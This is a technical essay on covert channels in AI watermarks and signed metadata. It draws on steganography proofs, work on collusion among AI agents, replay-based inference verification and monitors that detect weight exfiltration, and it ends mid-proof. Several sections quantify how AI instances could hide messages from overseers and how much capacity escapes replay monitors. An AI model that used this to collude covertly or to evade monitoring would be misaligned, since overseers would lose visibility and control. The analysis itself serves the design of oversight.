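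To read a message hidden in this high-capacity channel, the recipient has to know the signer's private key, which also lets the recipient forge the signer's signature. Anderson describes a slower method that works without sharing the key. The signer generates signatures until one happens to have the right bits in an agreed place. Ten bits take about 1,000 attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer, but each additional bit doubles the work.

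Simmons's 1985 paper also covered a second scheme, which the mathematician J. M. Pollard broke within a week of the conference presentation. ElGamal's scheme survived, and the US government later based its Digital Signature Algorithm on it. Simmons (1993), in *The Subliminal Channels in the U.S. Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, found that DSA had a similar channel. By 1998 Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature.

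Anderson's example of possible abuse, a digital passport, is closer to AI marking than the missiles are. A government could hide the holder's HIV status or criminal record in the passport's signature. The passport has to be signed, the issuer controls the signing software, and the holder can't see what else the signature contains. Anderson's remedy is a deterministic scheme, such as RSA, that always gives the same signature for the same message.

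### The signatures that C2PA allows

Docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, a documentation page for C2PA's open-source software, lists seven signature algorithms that version 1.0 of the standard allowed. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.82.1* shows a later release of the software supporting the same seven. They belong to three families:

| Family | C2PA's names | Random value in each signature? | What a recipient needs to recover it |
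|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | ES256, ES384, ES512 | Yes, unless the signer derives it by a fixed rule | The private key |
| RSA-PSS | PS256, PS384, PS512 | Normally yes | The public key |
| Ed25519 | Ed25519 | No, if the signer follows the standard | The private key, if the signer breaks the rule |

ECDSA is a version of the Digital Signature Algorithm that uses elliptic curves, and it has the same kind of hidden channel.

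RSA-PSS can also carry a hidden message, which is more surprising given Anderson's advice. Plain RSA is deterministic, but PSS adds a random value called a salt, normally 256 bits long in PS256, which the sender can replace with a message. Checking the signature reveals the salt, so a recipient needs only the public key to extract the message. If the sender has encrypted it, everyone else who checks the signature sees 256 random-looking bits, as they would in a file with no hidden message.

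Ed25519, a deterministic signature algorithm, comes closest to Anderson's remedy. But a dishonest signer can still choose the internal value that the algorithm is supposed to determine, and the signature will pass the ordinary check. Only someone with the private key can catch this, by recomputing the signature, so outsiders cannot detect an unexpected value even though the signer has no legitimate reason to produce one.

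A message could also be hidden outside the signature. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard, allows any additional field in the entry that describes the signing software. It also recommends setting aside 25 kilobytes of padding at first, because the software can't know the signature's size in advance, and then shrinking the padding to fit. Changing this padding doesn't invalidate the signature, so even someone without the private key could write there. But the padding is a poor hiding place because it should contain only zeros, which a simple program can check.

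The additional fields are harder to police because C2PA explicitly aims to let others add their own information without its input or approval. That is sensible for a standard that has to work for camera makers, newspapers and AI companies, but it means an unfamiliar field doesn't indicate that anything is wrong.

Signed metadata is a much clearer case for Simmons's principle than the watermark in Claude's or Gemini's text. The signing software writes exact values, and the recipient reads them without error. Many of these values are supposed to look random, and they can carry a message while the metadata still serves its open purpose. A zero-bit text watermark has no field that could hold a message, and using its word choices to carry one weakens the watermark.

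Metadata is easily lost, and European law doesn't require it for text in a chat window. But C2PA extended its signed records, a form of metadata, to plain text documents in version 2.3, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* writes the record into the text itself as invisible characters. A provider that adopted this voluntarily would put the signature's random bits into text, the medium language models mostly use. An overseer could strip out the invisible characters without changing a word, but that would also remove the signed record.

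### Printer dots

Many color laser printers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page, too faint to notice in ordinary light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern used by one line of Xerox printers. The dots encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, which most owners of these printers didn't know.

There may be an earlier example in text. Anderson and Petitcolas report that Margaret Thatcher "apparently" became so irritated by leaks in the 1980s that she had the cabinet's word processors programmed to encode each machine's identity in the spaces between words, so that leaked documents could be traced to disloyal ministers.

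These cases support only part of the argument. They show that a hidden mark can carry a payload without the knowledge of the people producing the marked pages. But nobody subverted the printer dots, which carried what the manufacturers intended. The payload also left little room to choose what to send, because the serial number is the same on every page from one printer and anyone who knows when a page was printed can work out the rest. Making a printer send a dishonest payload instead would have required new software, and the same requirement weakens the comparison between AI marks and Simmons's missiles.

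### Where the analogy fails

The Soviets were going to build the cryptographic module themselves, so they could have decided how it picked its keys or random numbers, and the Americans would have seen only the results. A language model doesn't usually have this control, because the sampler applies the watermark and other software signs the files.

With AI watermarks, the Soviet role belongs to whoever writes or alters the marking software, including an outside supplier or an AI agent with permission to change the code. Simmons's argument applies to all of them with little adjustment. It applies to a model that just generates text only if the model can influence the mark indirectly, and Simmons's work gives no reason to assume that it can.

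The missile plan also involved two rivals watching each other. The Americans had good reason to suspect a Soviet device, and treaty negotiators developed procedures to address such suspicions. Anderson describes one in which a country builds several copies of a device and the other country takes some of them apart. By contrast, an AI provider usually both writes the marking software and oversees the model. This makes the provider less likely to work against its own oversight, but it also means that nobody with an opposing interest routinely inspects the software.

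The treaty allowed each sensor to report a single bit. Ten more bits would have identified a silo, so even a tiny hidden channel would have ruined the plan. By contrast, two instances of a language model working together may openly exchange thousands of words, and the model can influence the choice of every word.

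## The case that a watermark adds no new way to hide messages

Anyone who could misuse a watermark to hide a message in those thousands of words could already hide the same message in unmarked text. This is the main reason to think the marking laws change little.

No single author makes the whole argument. The mathematics comes from research on steganography, most of which predates the marking laws and doesn't discuss them. That research shows that ordinary text can hide messages. The conclusion that a required watermark makes no difference also depends on the premise that the watermark gives a sender no better way to hide messages than ordinary text does.

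### When a hidden message counts as secure

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Willy knows how likely each possible letter is if Alice is writing innocently (the distribution P_C) and how likely it is if she is hiding messages (P_S). He reads a letter and has to decide which distribution it came from. Alice's scheme is secure to within ε if

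D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] ≤ ε

D, the relative entropy, measures in bits how much evidence an innocent letter gives, on average, that it is innocent. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test of the letter can do better than guessing, so the scheme is perfectly secure.

A small ε limits how well Willy can detect hidden messages. If he never accuses an innocent writer, he will miss at least a fraction 2^−ε of the letters that contain them. At ε = 0.01, he will miss at least 99.3%.

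Suppose a clumsy scheme for hiding messages gives "overcast" a 60% chance where a model with no hidden message would give it 50%. The relative entropy of that choice is about 0.03 bits, so Willy can catch at most 2% of the messages from that choice alone. Over 200 independent choices like it, the total is about 5.9 bits, and the limit on what he can catch rises to 98%. Repetition makes a clumsily hidden message easier to detect for the same reason that it makes a watermark detectable.

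Nobody knows P_C for letters between people. A language model computes the probability of every token, so anyone with the model and the prompt can calculate P_C, which helps both the sender and the warden.

### What the proofs establish

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn relaxed the definition in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), allowing the two distributions to differ as long as no warden with realistic computing power can tell them apart. They proved that secure steganography in this sense exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most everyday cryptography relies on them.

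The proof holds even against a warden who knows the scheme and the distribution of innocent messages, and who picks the message that Alice has to hide. He lacks only the key. Alice must be able to sample what she might innocently say next, and the conversation must contain some uncertainty. In the later journal version, Hopper and colleagues also proved the converse. Anyone who can hide messages securely can also generate convincing innocent ones, and hiding messages much longer than the key requires one-way functions.

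They called the sampling requirement the weakest point of their constructions. A person can't produce an independent version of the same letter on demand, and a real warden could exploit that. A language model meets the requirement easily, because the software only has to run the same prompt again.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, used Cachin's stricter definition to work out exactly which schemes achieve D = 0. The sender first encrypts the message so that it looks like random bits. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables that leaves each variable's own distribution unchanged. A scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it amounts to a coupling between the encrypted message and innocent text. The perfectly secure schemes that carry the most information are exactly those whose coupling has the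 lowest possible joint entropy.

The second result follows from a short formula:

information carried = H(message) + H(text) − H(message and text together)

Perfect security fixes the entropy of the text, so only the joint entropy of the message and text can change. For example, an encrypted bit and an even choice between "overcast" and "grey" each have 1 bit of entropy. If the two are independent, their joint entropy is 2 bits and the word carries no information about the encrypted bit. If each determines the other, their joint entropy is 1 bit and the word carries the whole encrypted bit. In both cases, "overcast" appears half the time.

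Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested an approximate version on GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured difference between output with a hidden message and output without one was about the size of the computer's rounding errors. Three earlier methods generally produced differences many orders of magnitude larger.

The theorem assumes that the text arrives unaltered and that the receiver knows the distribution, which in practice means having the same model and prompt. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the method makes some bit errors and needs a lot of computation for a full-sized vocabulary.

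Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, removed the need for the receiver to know the prompt or the model, so the receiver needs only the text and a secret key. Without the key, no efficient observer can distinguish the altered system from the original, even after sending it many prompts of their choice. The message can grow in proportion to the length of the text, provided that the text has enough entropy, spread fairly evenly. As a demonstration, Zamir had Llama 2 write an email asking a professor for an easy exam, with the initials "OZ" hidden in the wording as 10 bits.

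Zamir's method extends an undetectable watermark that Zamir designed with Christ and Gunn. Earlier, Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* built hidden-message codes out of watermarking codes, though only for content whose symbols are independent of each other. Both results turn a watermark into a message channel, but doing so requires control of the sampler, and someone who controls the sampler doesn't need an existing watermark to hide messages.

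### The limit for 200 tokens

Entropy limits all of these schemes. If the text has to keep its normal distribution, a message can only take the place of randomness that was already there. On average, then, it can't be longer than the text's entropy. At 1.5 bits per token, the 200 tokens at which the European duty begins can hide at most about

200 × 1.5 = 300 bits

At 4.7 bits per letter, that is enough for a message of about 64 letters. The table shows how the limit varies and how much text it takes to match the 122 free bits of a random file identifier.

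| Entropy per token (bits) | Most bits hidden in 200 tokens | Tokens needed for 122 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 244 |
| 1 | 200 | 122 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 82 |
| 2 | 400 | 61 |

The limit also helps check claims. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimate that a 30-second voice message could hide 225 kilobytes. But they put the speech model's entropy at 0.35 bits per audio sample, so at 24,000 samples a second the whole recording has only about 252,000 bits of entropy, or 31 kilobytes. They presumably meant 225 kilobits.

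Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved a matching result in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* for watermarks that leave the output distribution intact. A payload of ℓ bits needs about ℓ/h tokens, where h is the entropy per token. Payloads and covert messages therefore use the same entropy. Chen and colleagues proved that the tournament layers in SynthID-Text can't raise the average entropy, so the limit is 300 bits with or without a watermark.

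A marking law could add room for hidden messages in one way. If a sampler always picks the most likely token, its choices have no entropy and can't carry a watermark or a message. A provider that added randomness so that it could watermark the output would also make room for hidden messages. European law requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, so it gives providers little reason to do this.

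Working schemes can fall well short of the limit. Zamir's test hid an average of 17.9 bits in 100 tokens of GPT-2 output, while the limit at 1.5 bits per token would be 150 bits. Zamir wanted a simple demonstration, did not seriously try to improve the rate, and expected that others could raise it significantly.

### Controlling the sampler, or only the probabilities

Only someone who controls the random choices can get close to 300 bits. That could be an engineer at the provider, an attacker who has broken into its servers, or anyone running an open model on their own computer. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for sources with a limited memory, the number of hidden bits approaches the entropy as the text gets longer. According to *Shifting-Merging* (2025), methods borrowed from data compression also reach the theoretical limit. However, Schroeder de Witt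 and colleagues found that such methods don't generally achieve perfect security.

The counterfactual argument is most convincing when the sender is an insider who can tamper with the watermarking code. Such an insider can usually tamper with the rest of the sampler too, and could have done so before there was a watermark.

A model that only supplies probabilities has less control, because the sampler picks each word. If the model makes "overcast" and "grey" equally likely, it can't determine which one appears. To send a bit reliably, it has to make one of them almost certain, which means hiding the message in what it prefers to say, such as which example it gives first or whether it mentions a detail.

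The 300-bit limit doesn't directly apply to these messages. It measures the uncertainty that remains once the model has set its probabilities, but these messages are in the probabilities. Hiding them depends on how unsure the warden is about what probabilities an honest model would have assigned. A warden who sees only the text may accept any order for a list of examples, but one who also sees the probabilities may wonder why the model gave a 99.9% probability to a word that had several good alternatives. To apply Cachin's definition, someone then has to decide what the innocent distribution would have been, and no theorem determines it.

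*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists what a model would have to do by itself to achieve perfect security. It would have to sample from its own distribution, simulate its own output probabilities, store a random key as long as the message and approximate a minimum entropy coupling. Cruder methods need none of this, but they depend on gaps in what the warden can detect. Models at the time had limited abilities of this kind, although GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors. Models have since improved so much that these results are a poor guide to current ones.

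An outside attacker can also train a model to hide messages. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to hide 32-bit secrets in their wording, and a recipient could recover them with 87% accuracy. The attacker has to control the fine-tuning but not the prompts the model later receives.

### A mark with nothing to fill in

Even if ordinary text can hide messages, Claude's zero-bit watermark isn't a more convenient place for them, because it has no field for a model to fill. A model without the key can't tell the watermark from ordinary randomness in word choice, and a second instance that receives the text can't read the pattern either.

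A model could not easily do more to such a mark than weaken it, by writing so predictably that the detector misses the mark. This would send about one bit per text, and only to someone who could use the detector. Hiding the message in the wording would be far more efficient.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, argue that rules requiring "machine-readable" marks depend on someone being able to extract information from the mark. They add that a law can require a capability but can't change a mathematical inequality. The European Code, however, doesn't require the mark to carry a payload.

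The premise fails for marks that have room for a hidden message, such as multi-bit watermarks and the random identifiers in signed metadata. An image usually has far more entropy than its identifier, so the identifier adds little to the total a sender could hide. But hiding a message undetectably in the pixels requires control of the image generator and a careful scheme, whereas writing an identifier requires only access to the signing software. A legal requirement to use these marks can therefore make hiding a message much easier, even though it was already possible.

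### Editing, shared secrets and a legal excuse

One reply is that messages hidden in word choices usually break when someone edits the text, while providers design watermarks to survive light editing. Zamir acknowledges that the 2024 method isn't very robust. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden who is allowed to replace every letter with one he wrote himself can destroy any hidden message.

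If there are limits on how the warden can change letters, however, some information can get through. For each replacement he might send, there is some probability that an innocent letter would have permitted it. Let δ be the highest of these probabilities. Hopper and colleagues proved that a scheme designed to work against any warden with this δ can carry at most about log₂(1/δ) bits per letter, and that Alice can get close to this maximum. For example, if the warden replaces every letter with one of eight equally likely summaries, δ is 1/8, and Alice can still send up to 3 bits through her choice of what to say.

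Motwani and colleagues make the same point about paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a message hidden in the choice of meaning can survive. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) cites an experiment in which hidden messages survived paraphrasing. When one agent sends text straight to another, often nobody edits it. Surviving edits would give a required watermark an advantage as a channel if it carried a payload, but a zero-bit watermark only lets a detector tell that the watermark is present.

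Hidden messages normally need a shared secret, but Anderson suggested using a public key instead, and von Ahn and Hopper later proved in *Public-Key Steganography* that this can work. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret can send each other undetectable messages, though they still have to agree on a method. Two instances of one model start with the same training, which may help them agree, and in *Despite Instructions* (2026) agents without a prearranged code developed one through repeated contact. A watermark would matter here if it gave two instances a secret they otherwise lacked, but its key stays with the sampler and the detector.

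The strongest objection to this case is that a watermark requirement gives companies a legitimate reason to run code that could also hide messages. If an auditor finds that a company's software uses a secret key to choose each word, the company can point to the law. Without such a law, or a voluntary program like Google's, the company would have to explain the code.

This excuse helps a clumsy sender more than a skilled one, because a perfectly hidden message leaves nothing unusual in the text to explain. If "overcast" follows the same four tokens too often, an outsider who notices might attribute the pattern to the watermark, since a fixed key has the same effect. The provider can use the key to check whether the watermark favored "overcast" there, so the excuse works mainly on people without the key.

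## The case that a keyed watermark leaves less room for hidden messages

A provider with the key can explain why "overcast" turns up so often. If the watermark permits only one token at each step, the provider can also recompute the whole response and spot any token changed to send a message. Such a watermark would leave less room for hidden messages than ordinary sampling, which relies on random numbers that nobody can check afterwards.

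The evidence for this position comes from research on inference verification, which checks whether a particular model and sampler produced a given text. Those experiments used ordinary samplers without watermarks, and much of the work aims to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) by hiding them in its answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, come closest to connecting verification with watermarking. They compare their check to an "extremely brittle" watermark, one that breaks as soon as anyone departs from honest generation, but they don't argue that legally required watermarks would serve the same purpose.

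### How a key can leave only one permitted token

A simple sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. With four tokens at 25% each, a draw of 0.37 picks the second. A corrupted sampler can instead pick whichever token stands for the next two bits of a hidden message, and someone who sees only the text can't tell the difference.

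If the software instead computes the number from the key and the preceding tokens, anyone with the key and the probabilities can work out that the number had to be 0.37 and the token had to be the second. The sampler can't send a hidden message without picking a wrong token, so the capacity for hidden bits drops from 2 to zero. Anderson's remedy for digital signatures uses the same idea by allowing only one signature per message.

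Many systems use a different method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Once the random numbers are fixed, this method also allows only one token. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that derives those numbers from a key and the preceding tokens, so the key, the probabilities and the text so far fully determine each token. "Green list" watermarks don't fully determine the token, because they use the key to raise the probabilities of a secret part of the vocabulary and then draw at random as usual.

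A sampler that always took the most likely token would be just as easy to check, but it couldn't carry a watermark.

### What SynthID-Text leaves to chance

SynthID-Text's key doesn't fully determine each token, because one random draw remains even when software computes the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly.

An even choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy. A single layer reduces that to about 0.91 bits on average, and 30 layers reduce it to about 0.06. An auditor with only the key can therefore predict most of what an honest sampler would do. But a single unexpected token could be an honest draw, so the auditor would have to look for a pattern over many tokens.

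To make the choice fully checkable, the provider would also have to derive the remaining draw from a secret value or from a generator seed, a starting number that produces all the random numbers for a response. The same applies wherever the sampler skips the watermark because a run of tokens has repeated. A detector finds the watermark equally well with or without this step, so a provider doesn't need it for detection.

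An ordinary sampler with a recorded generator seed is as easy to check as a watermarked one, so checking doesn't require a watermark. But a key that the provider fixed in advance has one advantage. Rinberg and colleagues warn that anyone who can steer the random numbers has a covert channel. Software that chooses its own generator seeds could produce many versions of a response and keep one that fits a message, much as a dishonest signer can with signatures, and every token would still pass the check. With a fully determined watermark and a fixed key, the same prompt and settings always give the same response, so there are no other versions to choose from.

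But users who ask for a second answer would get the first one again. A provider that wants variety has to add a new number to each request, and that number must come from a system the sampler can't influence.

### Replaying a response

The replay check that Rinberg and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The server between the users and the model logs every prompt and response, along with the model release, the code version, the sampling settings and the generator seed.
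2. A separate, isolated machine selects some of these responses at random. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and response together to get the probabilities at every position.
3. At each position, it derives the token the sampler should have picked, given the text that actually came before.
4. It compares this token with the one in the response, and a security team investigates suspicious differences.

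Using the actual preceding text matters because a single different token would make a fresh generation diverge from the original. For example, a sentence that begins "the cat sat on" continues differently from one that begins "the cat sat beside". A model can also process existing text several times faster than it can write new text.

The provider needs to replay only a random selection of responses. If 1% of responses contain hidden messages, a selection of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of these. This works only if the sampler can't predict which responses the machine will select.

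Replay is compatible with current watermarks, according to Rinberg and colleagues, but the checking machine needs its own copy of any private key.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.

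In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran three open models on different chips and inference software, then replayed the responses with the same random seed to measure how often the tokens matched. The two 8-billion-parameter models matched on about 99% of tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on 97% to nearly 100% when the inference software was the same, and on 95% when it was different.

Even when the replay used the wrong generator seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because most tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the random numbers are. A match rate of 85% can therefore occur when the sampler did not use the prescribed numbers at all.

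DiFR makes the comparison more sensitive by measuring how far the chosen token fell short of the expected one, so a near-tie counts much less than a wide gap. With this score, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version of it compressed to 4-bit numbers.

Every allowance for rounding gives a corrupted sampler some freedom back. If two tokens are acceptable at 1% of positions and only one is acceptable everywhere else, the limit is

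0.01 × log₂ 2 = 0.01 bits per token

or 10 bits in 1,000 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues prove a general version. If a fraction p of positions have q acceptable tokens, a hidden message can carry only slightly more than p × log₂ q bits per token. They suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2 as an approximation for their models, which gives 0.02 bits. The proof assumes that the recipient doesn't know the generator seed, that the sender can try only a limited number of alternatives, and that each random number depends on the preceding text. Many watermarks already come close to meeting the last condition, since SynthID-Text, for example, computes its scores from the last four tokens.

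Providers could also reduce the rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues point to software that always adds numbers in the same order, so a replay on the same hardware gives exactly the same result. An auditor could then reject every mismatch.

### How much still gets through

The check has to accept more tokens than the simple approximation suggests, or it would raise too many false alarms. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested the method of Rinberg and colleagues on six models and found that ordinary prompts left room for 0.067 to 0.119 bits per token. These are upper limits, so a working scheme would probably carry less.

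Rinberg and colleagues describe their result as slowing a thief down by a factor of more than 200. That figure compares the remaining capacity with the roughly 17 bits per token a sender could transmit by choosing freely from the entire vocabulary. But text produced that way would be gibberish, and the entropy of normal text already limits a sender who wants to go unnoticed.

The DiFR measurements allow a fairer comparison for two of the models. They include how improbable each honest token was, and averaging these values approximates the text's entropy.

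| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text, no replay check (bits per token) | about 0.73 | about 0.39 |
| With a replay check (bits per token, at most) | 0.068 | 0.119 |
| Reduction compared with the whole vocabulary | 252 times | 146 times |
| Reduction compared with normal text | about 11 times | about 3 times |

The two sets of experiments used different prompts, so the figures in the last row are approximate. They still suggest that replay reduces the capacity for well-hidden messages by a factor of around 3 to 11, far less than 200.

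A slowdown that stops someone from stealing a model's weights may not matter much to someone sending a short message. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. A message of 64 letters, or about 300 bits, would need at least 4,400 tokens from the Llama model or 2,500 from the Qwen model, which two AI agents working together could exchange in an afternoon.

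The remaining capacity also depends on the prompt. Kezins found that prompts designed to make the output less predictable roughly doubled the capacity, which cut the slowdown to a factor of between 60 and 118. A provider that sets its thresholds using ordinary conversations would therefore underestimate how much a sender who also controls the prompts could hide.

### Telling a message from rounding errors

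A provider can further reduce the capacity for hidden messages by combining evidence from many responses. It can't raise an alarm at every mismatch, because honest runs produce mismatches too. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) report that in honest runs of four models, only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the replay, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one such token.

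A sampler that deviated exactly as often as rounding does would go unnoticed if a checker only counted mismatches. The size of the gap between the top two tokens is more informative. Rounding alone caused mismatches at roughly 10% to 40% of the positions with the smallest gaps, but at fewer than 0.1% of those with the widest.

Their monitor first estimates from trusted responses how often mismatches occur at different gap sizes. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises when mismatches at wide gaps are more common than expected. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. As long as the prompts and equipment stay comparable, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

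The monitor caught every simulated attack by a sampler that didn't know which token the replay would expect, typically after 6 to 14 responses. A sampler that did know could make its deviations look more like rounding errors, and the results then varied by model. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always detected a channel of about 0.026 bits per token within 250 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest sampling produces more mismatches at wide gaps, it never detected a channel of 0.030 bits per token in 250 responses. At about 70,000 tokens, those responses would have carried some 2,100 hidden bits.

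The watermark argument has a problem because a sampler that applies a watermark normally has the key. If the sampler is corrupted, it knows which token the replay will produce. To avoid this, the provider could keep the key in a separate system that releases the random numbers for each token only after the sampler has committed to the previous one. Rinberg and colleagues describe this arrangement and prove their tightest limit for it, but it requires constant communication between the two systems.

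### What a replay can't check

Replay requires the prompt, the model's weights, the sampling code and the key or generator seed. A provider has all of these for its own models. Outsiders can replay an open model if the service discloses its sampling method and seeds, but they can't replay a closed one. Anthropic is giving regulators, researchers, journalists and some other groups access to its watermark detector in a private preview. They can use it to check whether Claude's watermark is present, but they would also need the weights and the original prompt to replay the output.

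Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a provider show that it ran the right calculation without handing over the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this approach on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but proves only parts of the calculation. In the largest test, the random selection covered 3 of 161 candidate parts, so a single false one had only a 1.9% chance of being included.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same principle to agreements between parties that don't trust each other's hardware, like the missile treaties. All traffic passes through the verifier's equipment, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks outputs at random and challenges the other side to show that a permitted calculation predicts them well. The better the calculation predicts the outputs,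 the less other information they can carry.

Faster methods of generating text complicate replay too. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them, so the server would have to record how it arrived at each token. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested this.

The most important limit is that a replay checks whether the sampler followed the model's probabilities, but not why the model assigned them. If a model makes "overcast" almost certain because the word is a signal to another instance, the trusted copy will assign the same probability, and the token will match. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior.

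Replay should be able to detect a secret swap to a model trained to hide messages, because the trusted copy would assign different probabilities. But if the trusted copy was trained the same way, the probabilities will match and the messages will go undetected.

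## How many hidden bits a watermark can carry and keep through editing

The best text watermarks with a payload deliver about 30 bits in 200 tokens, roughly a tenth of the 300-bit limit set by the text's entropy. But the receiver needs only the key to read the payload, and much of it survives light editing. European law doesn't require a payload in text, so these figures apply only where a provider or someone else who controls the sampler adds one.

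### Sending bits by choosing a key

The simplest way to give a zero-bit watermark a payload is to choose among several keys. If the sender and receiver share a numbered list of 2ᵇ keys, the choice of key carries b bits. The receiver runs the detector once with each key and picks the one with the highest score. The number of keys doubles with each added bit, so a 24-bit message needs almost 17 million.

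Trying every possible message soon becomes impractical. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier scheme of this kind took 113 seconds for a 24-bit message. Each extra bit doubles the work, and the paper estimates that 48 bits would take 1.85 billion seconds, about 59 years. Its own scheme takes 0.01 seconds because the receiver decodes each bit separately, using a key that assigns each token to one bit of the message.

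More keys also mean more chances to flag a human text by mistake, as in the earlier example with 256 patterns. No clever design avoids this cost. Haiyun He and colleagues proved a limit on the error rate in earlier work, and Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, construct two schemes that reach it. If a distortion-free watermark may flag at most a fraction α of unmarked texts, whatever those texts are like, the lowest possible chance of missing a message is

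1 − Σ min(α / 2ᵇ, P(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts x, and P(x) is the probability that the model writes x. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding limit for zero-bit watermarks in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*. Without distortion, it is the same formula with α in place of α / 2ᵇ. Detecting a watermark that carries b bits is therefore as hard as detecting a zero-bit watermark with a false alarm limit 2ᵇ times stricter.

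For 24 bits and a 1% limit, the rate is about one false alarm in 1.7 billion. An ideal scheme would need texts with roughly log₂(1.7 billion), or 31 bits, of entropy, which is only about 20 tokens at 1.5 bits per token. Practical schemes need many more tokens, partly because a normal sampler picks one token at a time, whereas the ideal scheme selects the whole text at once.

The receiver also needs fewer tokens if the keys are related. For a one-bit message, *MirrorMark* uses a single key and reverses all the scores to send the other value. In the one-layer tournament with an even choice between two tokens, marked text has an average score of 0.625. That average would fall to 0.5 under an unrelated key, but it falls to 0.375 under the reversed scores, which doubles the gap between the right and wrong answers from 0.125 to 0.25. The random variation in that gap grows too, so the net saving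 is about half the tokens.

### The capacity when the receiver has only the key

*ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) treats a multi-bit watermark as a noisy channel. The sampler transmits a message through its choice of tokens. The receiver has the tokens and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. Uncertainty about those probabilities acts as noise, because a receiver who sees "overcast" can't tell whether the sampler chose it to encode the message or because no other word was possible.

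They define the capacity as

R = max I(W; X), subject to Pr(X = x | Q = q) = q(x) for every x and q

where:

- R is the capacity in bits per token.
- Q is the model's set of next-token probabilities, which varies from one position to the next. A lowercase q is one particular set, and q(x) is the probability it gives to token x.
- W is a symbol computed from the message and the shared key.
- X is the token that the sampler picks, using a rule that takes W and q as inputs.
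- I(W; X) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the token reveals about W.
- "max" means the best choice of both the rule and the distribution of W.

The condition after "subject to" requires the watermark to be distortion-free when averaged over keys. The formula also assumes that each position's probabilities are drawn independently from the same source. Real text doesn't meet this assumption, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

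Gilani and colleagues calculate the capacity for a simple case in which the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, and every pair of tokens is equally likely to come up. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, numbered 1 to 3. The sampler picks the lower number of the pair to send a 0 and the higher to send a 1. Token 1 therefore always means 0, and token 3 always means 1. Token 2 could mean either, and it appears a third of the time, so the channel carries ⅔ of a bit per token. In a large vocabulary, most tokens leave some doubt about the bit, and the capacity falls to about 0.28 bits per token.

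A sampler that had access to several choices in advance would do better. Diffusion language models come close to this because they fill in a block of tokens together, not strictly from left to right. For the same two-token case, *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) reaches 0.5 bits per token. Its method divides the vocabulary into two halves and encodes bits in which half each token belongs to. The two tokens fall in different halves in about half of all pairs, and the sampler has a free choice only in those pairs. The receiver doesn't know which positions those were, but a sender who does can use an error-correcting code to work around the rest.

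| Even choice between two tokens | Bits per token | Bits in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver also knows the model's probabilities | 1 | 200 |
| Sampler sees ahead; receiver has the key and general statistics of the text | 0.5 | 100 |
| Sampler sees one choice at a time; receiver has only the key | 0.28 | 56 |
| Probabilities exactly unchanged for each single key and message | 0 | 0 |

### Why an exact match for every key leaves no room

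The last row of the table is a theorem that Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMark*, prove in a few lines. Suppose that under a given key k, a watermark leaves the model's probabilities exactly as they were, whatever message m it carries:

Pr(X = x | M = m, K = k) = q(x) for every m

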